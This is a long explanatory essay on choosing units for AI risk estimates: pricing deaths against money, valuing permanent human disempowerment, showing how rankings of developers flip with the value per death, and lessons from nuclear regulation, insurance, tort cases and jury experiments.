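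The 20% figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. People who move to freer countries usually also get better wages and more safety, and those who stay may do so for their families. Both groups can also reverse their choice, and neither choice changes the rest of the world, whereas permanent disempowerment would leave people with nowhere to move to.

Individual payments also don't measure the value of a shared institution. A citizen might sell one vote for as little as $100, but only because other people keep theirs and a single vote almost never decides an election. If everyone alive sold at that price, the total would be $820 billion, or 0.7% of a year's world output, and none of them would have any say in government.

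People's preferences could change as they lose power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and they expect AI to make a growing share of culture. People who grew up under AI rule might be content with it and unwilling to pay anything to end it. An analyst could use today's preferences instead, but would have to explain why those preferences should apply to people who don't share them.

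### Asking how many deaths would be as bad

A survey could estimate the exchange rate by asking people how many deaths would be as bad as humanity permanently losing control of its future with nobody killed. This method doesn't rely on income or wages, but it assumes that respondents share an idea of what losing control involves and can weigh it against millions of deaths.

Both assumptions are doubtful. One respondent may imagine a kindly AI administration and another a prison camp. Such judgements also change easily. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder affected respondents' answers.

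Even clear answers would have to be combined into one figure. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 say 10 million deaths, 30 say 1 billion and 10 say 8 billion. The median is 10 million, but the mean is about 1.1 billion. Some respondents would refuse to answer or say that no number of deaths is enough. Excluding them removes the people who care most about control, but the mean can become infinite if they are counted.

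### Treating it as extinction

The simplest rule is to count permanent disempowerment as 8.2 billion deaths, because both outcomes are existential catastrophes. This makes sense for someone who agrees with Parfit that most of the loss from extinction is the loss of the long future, and who also thinks a future without human control is worth almost nothing. But Ord's category of dystopia covers only futures with little or no value, so putting every form of disempowerment in it assumes that all such futures are nearly worthless, which is the point in dispute. The rule makes even less sense on a person-affecting view, because it counts 8.2 billion deaths even if nobody dies.

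The developer would also get no credit in the estimate for a safeguard that turned certain extinction into a bloodless takeover, even though the safeguard would save 8.2 billion lives.

With the invented inputs above, a 1% chance of bloodless, permanent disempowerment comes out as follows:

| Method | Equivalent deaths if it happens | Expected harm at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Count only deaths | 0 | 0 |
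| Survey, median answer | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Willingness to pay 20% of income | 320 million | 3.2 million |
| Survey, mean answer | 1.1 billion | 11 million |
| Same as extinction | 8.2 billion | 82 million |

Better surveys might narrow this range, but analysts would still have to decide whether to use the median or the mean, and how much to value future generations.

### A separate probability

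Estimators can instead report the probability of permanent disempowerment separately, without converting it into deaths or money. Readers can then weight it as they see fit, and people who disagree about the value of self-government can still debate the probability. If the published figure changes, it is because estimators have changed their view of how likely disempowerment is, not how bad it would be.

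The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for a milder political harm. Its question about an AI catastrophe counts only deaths, but the same survey asked separately how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert gives about a 25% chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid. This forecast counts countries, and it is useful without being converted into deaths or dollars.

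Permanent disempowerment is harder to define than a change in a country's classification, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence through indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share of the most popular content that humans create. These indicators could show whether people are losing influence but not when the loss becomes irreversible, so a forecast would still need to define that point.

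The main objection to giving disempowerment a separate probability is that decision-makers may ignore a harm that isn't measured in the same unit as other harms. A company that spends its safety budget wherever it prevents the most expected deaths per dollar will spend nothing on a risk that isn't stated in deaths. The opposite mistake is to let any reduction in the chance of disempowerment outweigh every other benefit. Suppose one safeguard prevents 500 expected deaths a year, and another lowers the yearly chance of disempowerment by 1 in a trillion. Choosing the second means treating disempowerment as worse than 500 trillion deaths, about 60,000 times the number of people alive.

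A break-even figure guards against both mistakes. If the second safeguard lowered the chance of permanent disempowerment by 1 in 100,000 instead, it would be the better choice for anyone who thinks that outcome is worse than 50 million deaths (500 × 100,000). Three of the five methods in the table give a value above 50 million. The company would still have to choose, but it could publish the break-even figure with its decision so that readers could see exactly where they disagreed.

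## How the unit changes the ranking of developers

Break-even figures are also useful for comparing whole developers. Take two invented ones. Criminals use developer A's models mostly for fraud and theft, while developer B's models are better at biology and so more useful to someone making a pathogen. Their expected harm in a year is:

| | Economic damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $20 billion | 100 |
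| Developer B | $2 billion | 1,000 |

B has ten times A's expected deaths but a tenth of its economic damage. Monetized harm combines the two by converting deaths to dollars. At a VSL of $14 million, roughly the figure that DOT uses, deaths add $1.4 billion to A's economic damage and $14 billion to B's. The totals are $21.4 billion for A and $16 billion for B, so A is about a third worse on this measure.

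### The value per death at which the order flips

Write $D$ for a developer's economic damage, $N$ for its expected deaths and $V$ for the value per death. The two totals are equal when $D_A + V N_A = D_B + V N_B$. Solving for $V$ gives the flip point:

$$V^* = \frac{D_A - D_B}{N_B - N_A} = \frac{\$20\text{ billion} - \$2\text{ billion}}{1{,}000 - 100} = \$20 \text{ million}$$

A is worse if each death is valued at less than $20 million, and B is worse if the value is higher. The ratio between the two triggers in California's SB 53 is also $20 million per death, so anyone who treats those triggers as equally bad should rank A and B equally, at $22 billion each.

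The US health department's recommended range, $6.6 million to $21.5 million, includes the flip point, so two analysts could both use values within it and disagree about which developer is more dangerous. At the top of the range, B's total is $23.5 billion and A's is about $22.2 billion.

A flip point exists only if one developer causes more deaths and the other causes a larger financial loss. If A caused 2,000 deaths instead of 100, it would be worse on both measures. The formula would give minus $18 million, so no price on a life would make B the worse developer.

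A ranking can be wrong even if everybody agrees on the unit, because errors in the estimates move the flip point a lot. If A's damage is really $10 billion, the order flips at $8.9 million, and B is worse at DOT's rate. If instead B's deaths are really 3,000, it flips at $6.2 million. These errors are small compared with those in the cybercrime and bioterrorism estimates described earlier.

### Lower values for poorer victims

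The $14 million is an American figure, and many of the victims would live elsewhere. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated a VSL for 189 countries. They started from $9.6 million for the US and scaled it in proportion to national income. Using their averages for the World Bank's four income groups, and assuming that all the victims live in the same group, the totals are:

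| Where the victims live | VSL | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | $6.4 million | $20.6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Upper-middle-income | $1.2 million | $20.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Lower-middle-income | $420,000 | $20.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Low-income | $107,000 | $20.0 billion | $2.1 billion |

A's total hardly changes because nearly all of its harm is financial. B's total falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, although 1,000 people die in every row. These VSLs are about ten years old, and DOT's has risen by nearly half since 2015, but A would still be worse in every row if they were all raised by half. B would be worse only if its victims were about as rich as people in Bermuda, which had the highest VSL of the 189 countries, at $18.3 million.

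B could use this to improve its figures. If it moved from rich countries to lower-middle-income ones and caused its 1,000 deaths there, its monetized harm would drop from $16 billion to less than $3 billion, but its expected deaths would stay the same.

The values for the poorest countries are also the least certain. Viscusi and Masterman had 953 estimates from wage studies, but only 190 came from outside the US, and none from a low-income country. The $107,000 is extrapolated from richer countries, on the assumption that the VSL keeps falling in proportion to income even at the lowest incomes.

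### Adding extinction and disempowerment

Suppose A's models also create a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction each year, and B's create a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies. In the table, the economic damage from extinction is set at one year of lost world output.

| | Economic damage | Expected deaths | Monetized harm at $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as before | $20 billion | 100 | $21.4 billion |
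| A with the extinction risk | $21 billion | 82,100 | $1,170 billion |
| B as before | $2 billion | 1,000 | $16 billion |
| B with the disempowerment risk | $2 billion | 1,000 | $16 billion |

Extinction now accounts for 99.9% of A's expected deaths and 98% of its monetized harm. A is now worse than B in both units, so there is no flip point and the choice of unit no longer affects the order. The order is the same in both units only because one guess, the extinction risk, decides it. An extinction risk of 1 in 9 million would be enough to give A as many expected deaths as B, and no forecaster can reliably tell 1 in 9 million from 1 in 90 million. If someone then gave B an extinction risk of 1 in 50,000, B would again be worse in both units, regardless of the two developers' records on fraud and pathogens.

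A headline figure for economic damage errs in the opposite direction and barely reflects the extinction risk, because a year of world output is about $117 trillion, and 1 in 100,000 of that is only $1.2 billion.

B's new risk changes nothing in the table, even though it is a hundred times as likely as A's. By expected deaths, B looks 82 times safer than A. To see how much depends on leaving disempowerment out, one can ask how many deaths it would have to be equivalent to before B drew level:

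$$\frac{82{,}100 - 1{,}000}{0.001} = 81.1 \text{ million}$$

So B is the worse developer for anyone who thinks a permanent loss of human control is worse than the deaths of 81 million people, about 1% of those now alive. Of the five ways of counting disempowerment in the earlier table, two give fewer deaths than that and three give far more. The ranking of the invented developers therefore depends on how bad someone thinks disempowerment is, which neither unit measures.

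### A reversal in real data

Rankings like these also reverse in real data, such as records of accidents in the energy industry. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost* analyses 4,450 energy accidents between 1800 and 2018, which killed more than 278,000 people and did about $421 billion of economic damage. Coal had the most accidents, almost half of the total. Hydroelectric dams had the deadliest accidents, with 67% of the deaths, and nuclear power had by far the most expensive ones.

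When deaths are converted into money, dams clearly rank worse than nuclear power, at least at American values. Dams caused about 186,000 of the deaths, which come to $2.6 trillion at DOT's rate. Even if nuclear accidents had caused all $421 billion of the damage and every one of the other deaths, which they did not, dams would rank worse at any value above about $4.5 million per death. At the low-income VSL of $107,000, the dam deaths come to only $20 billion, which would probably put nuclear power back at the top of the ranking.

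In this dataset "money" therefore supports either ranking, depending on whether it means economic damage or monetized harm.

### The closest attempt for real AI models

Nobody has yet ranked real developers by expected harm. The Future of Life Institute gives developers letter grades for their safety and security practices. Neither these grades nor Anthropic's verbal ratings use a unit of harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026, comes closest to comparing developers in units of harm. They wanted minimum thresholds that all frontier developers could share, because companies' own thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them, and the differences could start a race to the bottom on safety. Although they were not trying to rank developers, their method produces a yearly harm figure for a model of a given ability, and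 they calculated it for the ability levels of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

They use a different unit for each of three dangers:

- expected economic damage in dollars for cyberattacks
- expected casualties for biological attacks
- the rate of AI progress for automated AI research

They accept that an analyst could convert the casualties into money at DOT's rate. But they regard casualties as the natural unit for biology, and would rather compare them with SB 53's death trigger than add a disputable value per death.

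That position is reasonable for someone setting a separate threshold for each danger, but it doesn't help with comparing developers. If one developer does more to enable cyberattacks and the other does more to enable biological attacks, the ranking depends on the disputed value. Anterola and colleagues don't face this problem because they put no number on biological harm.

They don't estimate the harm from automated AI research. Faster research could make every other danger worse, but it has no precedent, and they see no feasible way to model how it would lead to harm. Their proposed threshold is instead AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, and a multiple of a trend can't be added to a number of dollars or deaths. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days up to the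 release of Claude Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as the trend, which is below the threshold.

### The cyber figures

Only the cyber part of their work yields figures for harm. Anterola and colleagues divided GovAI's $500 billion baseline for cybercrime among ten types of attack. For each type they estimated how many extra attempts AI would lead to, as a share of today's number, and how often the extra attempts would succeed:

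$$\text{added harm} = \text{extra share} \times \text{attempts today} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts today, a 10% increase in attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, which gives 3,000 extra successes and $12 billion. The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year for a model at Mythos Preview's level and $55.9 billion for one at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both totals assume a public API, which lets anyone send the model requests over the internet.

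The whole $12 billion gap between the models comes from one test, a long simulated attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Anterola and colleagues use those fractions as the success rates for two types of attack on large companies, and every other input is the same for both models.

Ten runs are too few to conclude that one model is more dangerous than the other. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 runs, which would shrink the gap to $3 billion. For 2 successes in 10, the statistical interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%, so chance alone could put GPT-5.5's total anywhere between $51 billion and $67 billion.

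Most of the money does not depend on that test. Common cybercrime, such as phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms, accounts for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the Mythos Preview figure. A model that failed all ten runs would still have a total of $49.9 billion. So the totals mainly reflect how much common cybercrime AI might add, and to a lesser extent the advanced hacking ability that made people worry about these models.

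Who can use a model makes a much bigger difference than which model it is:

| Access to a model at Mythos Preview's level | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

These differences could reverse the order of the two models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which is closest to the row for vetted customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with additional safeguards. If that counts as a filtered public API, the same reduction factors give GPT-5.5 an estimate of about $33 billion, around a hundred times the estimate for Mythos Preview. With equal access, the estimate for Mythos Preview is a fifth higher than the one for GPT-5.5.

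This reversal is only as reliable as the factors, which Anterola and colleagues chose without a source and describe as targets for audits to check. To bring the estimate for a model at Mythos Preview's level below $1 billion a year, a developer's safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. They don't claim that any existing safeguards do this.

They also acknowledge the other weaknesses. Every dollar figure scales with the $500 billion baseline, so the $67.9 billion total could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion within that baseline's 90% interval. The 73% share for common crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding, because they fitted the ten types of attack to the baseline. They also count only harm from attackers. If defenders using AI prevented half of the added common crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They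 call the figures a first calibration and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation.

### The same figures in equivalent deaths

Dividing by DOT's current VSL of $14.2 million turns the $67.9 billion into about 4,780 equivalent deaths a year and the $55.9 billion into about 3,940. For someone who accepts that VSL, losing the $67.9 billion would be as bad as about 4,780 deaths. The converted figures don't forecast deaths, and they leave out any real deaths from cyberattacks.

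The conversion can't change the order of the two models either, since it divides both figures by the same number. Mythos Preview stays 21% above GPT-5.5 in any unit. Oddly, though, a theft is equivalent to more deaths when the analyst places a lower value on a life. The $67.9 billion equals about 57,000 deaths at $1.2 million per death, the VSL for upper-middle-income countries, and about 635,000 at $107,000.

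Equivalent deaths are useful when there are real deaths to compare them with. Righetti's main scenario for AI-enabled bioterrorism has 12,000 additional deaths a year, which would equal $67.9 billion of cybercrime if each death were valued at about $5.7 million. Bioterrorism is worse at DOT's higher value per death, while cybercrime is worse at the lower average values for middle-income and low-income countries. The comparison is loose because Righetti assumed a different AI system, with no safeguards.

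The $12 billion gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equals 845 deaths at DOT's rate. If GPT-5.5's biological risk were higher by more than 845 expected deaths a year, GPT-5.5 would be worse overall, even with equal access. That difference is only 7% of Righetti's figure. Nobody has published estimates that could show which model has the higher biological risk, or whether the gap exceeds that threshold.

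### When developers choose the unit

Developers who publish an estimate can currently choose its unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that established practice in risk management calls for comparable scales but not a single value. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives high-level examples of risk estimates, but there is little specific guidance on how to present them.

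With that freedom, A would report expected deaths, which are a tenth of B's, and B would report economic damage, which is a tenth of A's. Both figures would be true, and each developer would look ten times safer than the other. B might also report monetized harm, which sounds more complete and still favours B when each death is valued at $14 million.

A developer can get the same effect by choosing what to divide by. In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic gives the example of American coal mining, where accidents killed far fewer miners per ton of coal in 1970 than in 1950, but slightly more per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may care about the rate per ton, while a union will care about the rate per employee.

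The equivalent for AI would be harm per user. If A has 50 million users and B has a billion, A causes two deaths per million users and B causes one, so B can call its product half as deadly although it kills ten times as many people. A rate per user might be the right figure for judging how dangerous an average customer is. But most victims of an epidemic would not be customers, so the total is what matters for them.

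Severity scores can hide the choice of unit, but they don't remove it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales for different kinds of harm, with steps such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. If the damage scale also rises in tenfold steps, A is one step above B for damage and one step below it for deaths, so an assessor who adds up the steps ranks them equally.

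This tie depends on exchange rates between deaths and money that hardly anyone would defend if they saw them. Going from 10 to 100 deaths counts as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion of damage, which values each additional death at $100 million. Going from 100,000 to a million deaths counts as much as that same increase in damage, which values each additional death at $10,000, one ten-thousandth as much.

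There is no evidence that an AI developer has chosen a unit of harm to flatter itself, mostly because developers publish so few numerical estimates. They publish more benchmark results, and they do seem to be selective about those. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on responsible AI benchmarks remain sparse. That could reflect a lack of good safety benchmarks as well as a wish to look good.

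A's managers might choose deaths as the unit because they sincerely believe that lives matter more than money. But outsiders, and perhaps the managers themselves, would find it hard to tell whether that belief or A's better ranking motivated the choice. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic (1999) points out that every way of summarizing deaths contains a value judgement, including treating all deaths as equal. He calls defining risk "an exercise in power", because the definition can determine which option looks best.

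The headline unit also affects what a developer fixes. Suppose A can afford either to halve the theft, which prevents $10 billion of damage, or to prevent 10 deaths. If its headline is in expected deaths, only the second option improves it, so A has a reason to prevent the deaths, which values each one at $1 billion or more. If B reports economic damage, it would rather prevent $100 million of theft than 500 deaths, which values each death below $200,000. Both companies would improve their published figures, but by any ordinary VSL, each could do far more good by spending the same money on the other option.

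This is hard to detect from a single total, but a reader can recover both the deaths and the economic damage from two totals calculated with different VSLs. Suppose A publishes monetized harm of $21.4 billion at $14 million per death and $20.7 billion at $7 million. Dividing the $0.7 billion difference by the $7 million difference in VSL gives 100 deaths, and subtracting their value from either total leaves $20 billion of economic damage. A reader who does the same for B can calculate the VSL at which the ranking flips, whichever unit each company chose.

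## Which unit serves regulators, courts, insurers and the public

The best unit for a risk estimate also depends on who uses it. A regulator deciding whether a rule is worth its cost needs the benefit in money, because the cost is in money. A regulator limiting the danger an industry may create can set the limit in deaths without putting a monetary value on life. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does both for the same reactors.

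### Nuclear limits in deaths

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from August 2025, gives the two numerical objectives that the agency adopted in 1986:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

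Industry guidance for newer reactor designs translates these into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Nobody could check such small risks by counting deaths, so in practice the NRC relies on engineering measures that are easier to estimate. The chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactive material below 1 in 100,000.

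The 0.1% objectives limit the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths. For a power plant this makes little difference. If 1,000 people live within a mile and each faces an annual risk of 5 in 10 million, the expected deaths are 0.0005 a year. But an AI-enabled epidemic could reach anyone, and among 8.2 billion people the same individual limit would allow about 4,100 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figure of 12,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism is about three times that number. A regulator who copied the nuclear objective for AI would probably want to limit total deaths too.

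The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed limits of that kind in 1980. A plant was to cause fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and never more than 10. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill 10 to 200 people for the same output. The committee also wanted mild catastrophe aversion, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as about 4,000. The final numerical objectives include neither the limits per kilowatt-hour nor the catastrophe aversion.

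### A price for radiation

The NRC switches to money when it considers improvements beyond what it regards as adequate protection. For changes to existing reactors, its staff first ask whether an improvement would make a plant substantially safer, and then whether the gain justifies the cost. To compare the two they need a price for radiation. NRC (2022) multiplied a VSL by the chance that a given dose causes a fatal cancer:

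$$\$9.0 \text{ million} \times 0.00058 \approx \$5{,}200 \text{ per person-rem}$$

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem by each of ten people. An improvement that spares the public 1,000 person-rem prevents about 0.58 expected deaths and is worth $5.2 million, or $5,200 per person-rem. That value was $1,000 in 1983 and $2,000 in 1995. NRC staff also test their results with a low value of $2,600 and a high value of $7,800. The DOT's current VSL would give about $8,200, though part of the difference is inflation, because the formula uses 2014 dollars.

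The advisory committee worried in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis would become "a major factor, if not the major factor" in safety decisions. The final policy statement left out the price per person-rem, but the agency kept it in its separate guidance on regulatory analysis. In 2013 the commissioners wrote that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety. The agency therefore uses deaths to set the minimum level of safety and money to help decide how far to exceed it.

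In July 2026 the NRC was planning to weaken the rules that go beyond its minimum requirements. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the agency had proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Maximum doses would stay the same, and facilities would have to take stricter precautions as workers' potential doses approached them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering the bar. But without a requirement to weigh each reduction against its cost, a maximum gives an operator no reason to make a cheap improvement once doses are below it.

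The old principle assumes that every bit of radiation adds some risk. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at low doses it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. The price per person-rem has the same weakness because it assigns the same risk to each rem, no matter how many people share the dose.

### Fukushima

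The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows that a limit set in deaths can miss severe economic damage. A tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, a worker who developed lung cancer. In 2016 it put the cost of compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion. The accident was minor when measured by radiation deaths, but it was one of the most expensive disasters in history, with a cost equivalent to about 13,400 deaths at the DOT's rate.

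More than 2,000 people, most of them old, died from the strain of the evacuation and the disruption that followed, far more than died from the radiation. Including them raises the death count over two thousandfold, but at the DOT's rate they add about $28 billion, a seventh of the economic damage. An estimator who reports expected deaths from an AI-enabled attack also has to decide whether to include people who die because of the response.

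An accident like this would count for almost nothing under the NRC's numerical objectives. If nobody near the plant dies promptly, it adds nothing to the risk covered by the first objective, however often it happens. The limit on core damage helps indirectly. But a reactor exactly at that limit, with meltdowns as costly as Fukushima's, would cause expected economic damage of $19 million a year, equivalent to 1.3 deaths at the DOT's rate. If the same reactor had 1,000 neighbours, the objective for prompt deaths would allow 0.0005 expected deaths a year.

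The NRC had known about this gap for decades. Its advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies in 1980 but proposed no limit, because it had no sound basis for one. Staff raised land contamination again in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and in 2000, when they advised against a numerical goal because their tools for estimating contamination were weak. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changes to the regulatory framework, which could have included a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Three members preferred only to update the guidance for cost-benefit analysis, and the commissioners chose that option in 2013. Contaminated land can therefore affect whether an improvement is worth its cost, but no safety goal limits it directly.

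### Insurers and uninsurable catastrophes

Insurers have to use money as their unit, because they collect premiums and pay claims in it. The basic premium, before overheads and profit, is the expected payout, so for a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion claim it is $1 million a year. But the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. If the policy covers $1 billion and the accident does $190 billion of damage, the basic premium is still $1 million. Premiums are therefore a poor measure of catastrophic risk, even though they are in dollars.

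US nuclear law explicitly limits how much private insurers and reactor owners must pay for an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, and the owners of all the country's reactors share the next layer, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above that. An accident as costly as Fukushima would cost about twelve times that total.

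AI poses a further problem for insurers, because one faulty model can harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can pay for a large loss at one company, but perhaps not for ten thousand losses at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Two proposals from 2024 would charge developers for the risk of catastrophes that no insurer could cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers compulsory fees based on their risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that a developer can't pay damages for a disaster that bankrupts it or kills the people who would sue. He therefore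 proposes that courts add punitive damages (damages beyond what compensates the victim) when a small accident shows that the developer was running a much larger risk.

A simplified calculation shows how such a penalty depends on the price of a life. Suppose a system has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 10 million people, and a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident that reveals the danger:

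$$\frac{\text{expected harm nobody could collect}}{\text{chance of the small accident}} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 10^7 \times \$14.2\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$14.2 \text{ billion}$$

If the same 1 in a million is a chance of extinction, the penalty rises to $11.6 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. A court could perhaps collect the smaller penalty from a very large company, but not this one. The $11.6 trillion figure also depends on multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive, which makes little sense as a price for extinction. Trout's fees are easier to collect because developers would pay them every year without waiting for an accident, but the government would still need a figure for the harm.

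### The Ford Pinto

Courts also measure harm in money, and they have long awarded low damages for deaths. Damages in a wrongful death case mainly replace the income the victim's family has lost. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) notes that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is about ten times a worker's lost earnings. A company that prices deaths by what it expects to pay in court will therefore spend far too little on safety.

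Ford's analysis of fuel tanks in the early 1970s is the best-known example. A design change to prevent fires would have cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million in all. Ford estimated the benefits at $49.6 million, including 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, a figure based on court awards. The benefits would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000.

In 1972, a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly injured. The jury awarded about $3 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the court later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Ford's analysis became notorious as proof that the company had traded lives for profit, although Ford had prepared it in response to a proposed federal safety rule and it concerned fires in rollovers, not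 rear-end collisions.

General Motors had a similar document. In 1973 one of its engineers also used $200,000 per death and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Lawyers for burn victims in a later case said moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that with a VSL of $7 million, the benefit would have been $77 per car. For the same number of deaths, the change would cost about four times its benefit at the engineer's figure but only about one-ninth of its benefit at Viscusi's. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told a reporter, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

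### Mock jurors and cost-benefit analysis

These juries may have objected to the low value or to the calculation itself. In Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), 489 people eligible for jury service judged different versions of a case about a car company. The company had not made a change to the electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 a vehicle. The families had already received $800,000 in compensation for each victim, and the company had since fixed the design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi published a follow-up in 2002, in which 206 people judged two other versions.

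| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis with $800,000 per death | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis with $3 million per death, the regulator's own value | no lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

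Each prevented death would have cost $4 million, so the company in the third row had correctly applied the regulator's method, but it received the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that people anchored on the $3 million and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety.

The evidence is stronger for the size of the awards than for how often people favoured them. According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, analysis made punitive damages more frequent, but Viscusi later reported that the $800,000 version left the frequency unchanged. The drop to 76% when the company explained itself is encouraging, but the nine-point difference could be chance, because each version of the follow-up had about a hundred people. However, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports more generally that awards vary with how the economic analysis is presented at trial.

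Other scholars have doubts. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thinks the result is unsurprising after the Pinto controversy, and notes that the mock jurors were answering a survey. Real jurors hear both sides and argue with each other. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argues that a 2002 book of such experiments, to which Viscusi contributed, contains errors and overreaches. The mock jurors may also have had a defensible reason for punishing companies that did the analysis, since a company that has calculated the deaths can't claim that it didn't know about them.

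The experiments give AI developers a reason to fear publishing monetized harm, but they don't show that publishing expected deaths is safer. No version in the table included a company that estimated deaths without putting a dollar value on them, and a document that forecasts "1,000 expected deaths a year" might look even worse in court. Doing no analysis is also risky, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done none.

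Hindsight adds to the danger for any developer that publishes an estimate. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes a rail experiment in which mock jurors who decided before an accident favoured taking the risk, while those who judged the decision afterwards called it reckless. Judges did better, but they showed another bias that matters for AI, where estimates have very wide ranges. In a choice between two drugs, 57% of judges preferred an old one with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death to a new one with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000 but a range from zero to 1 in 50,000. They said that companies get less blame for familiar dangers.

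Viscusi wants legal protection for companies that analyse risks properly, together with larger penalties based on the VSL. General Motors paid a $35 million fine, the legal maximum, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch. At the VSL of $9.1 million then in use, the 13 deaths known at the time were valued at $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, valued at $455 million at the same VSL. Viscusi suggests that the company learned not to study safety because it feared lawsuits, but concedes that nobody has shown this.

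### How the public responds to numbers

People respond weakly to differences between large numbers of deaths. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) asked students how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. The students required about eleven times as many lives saved for the same money when the disease threatened more people, which suggests they were judging the share of victims saved rather than the number.

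Expected deaths are a problem as a public figure because readers may find 8,200 and 82,000 deaths a year equally terrible, even though the second number is ten times the first. The NRC's 0.1% comparison may be easier to grasp, because people know roughly how worried they are about ordinary accidents. But this kind of comparison hides the total, so it suits people living near a power plant better than potential victims of a pandemic.

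Stating the harm in money causes a different problem, because many people apparently find it offensive even to compare a life with money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital manager who had to choose between a $1 million operation to save a boy and other uses for the money. Participants thought worse of the manager for deliberating a long time, even if the boy got the operation. A developer that publishes the monetary value it assigns to a death may therefore lose public trust for being more open than its competitors.

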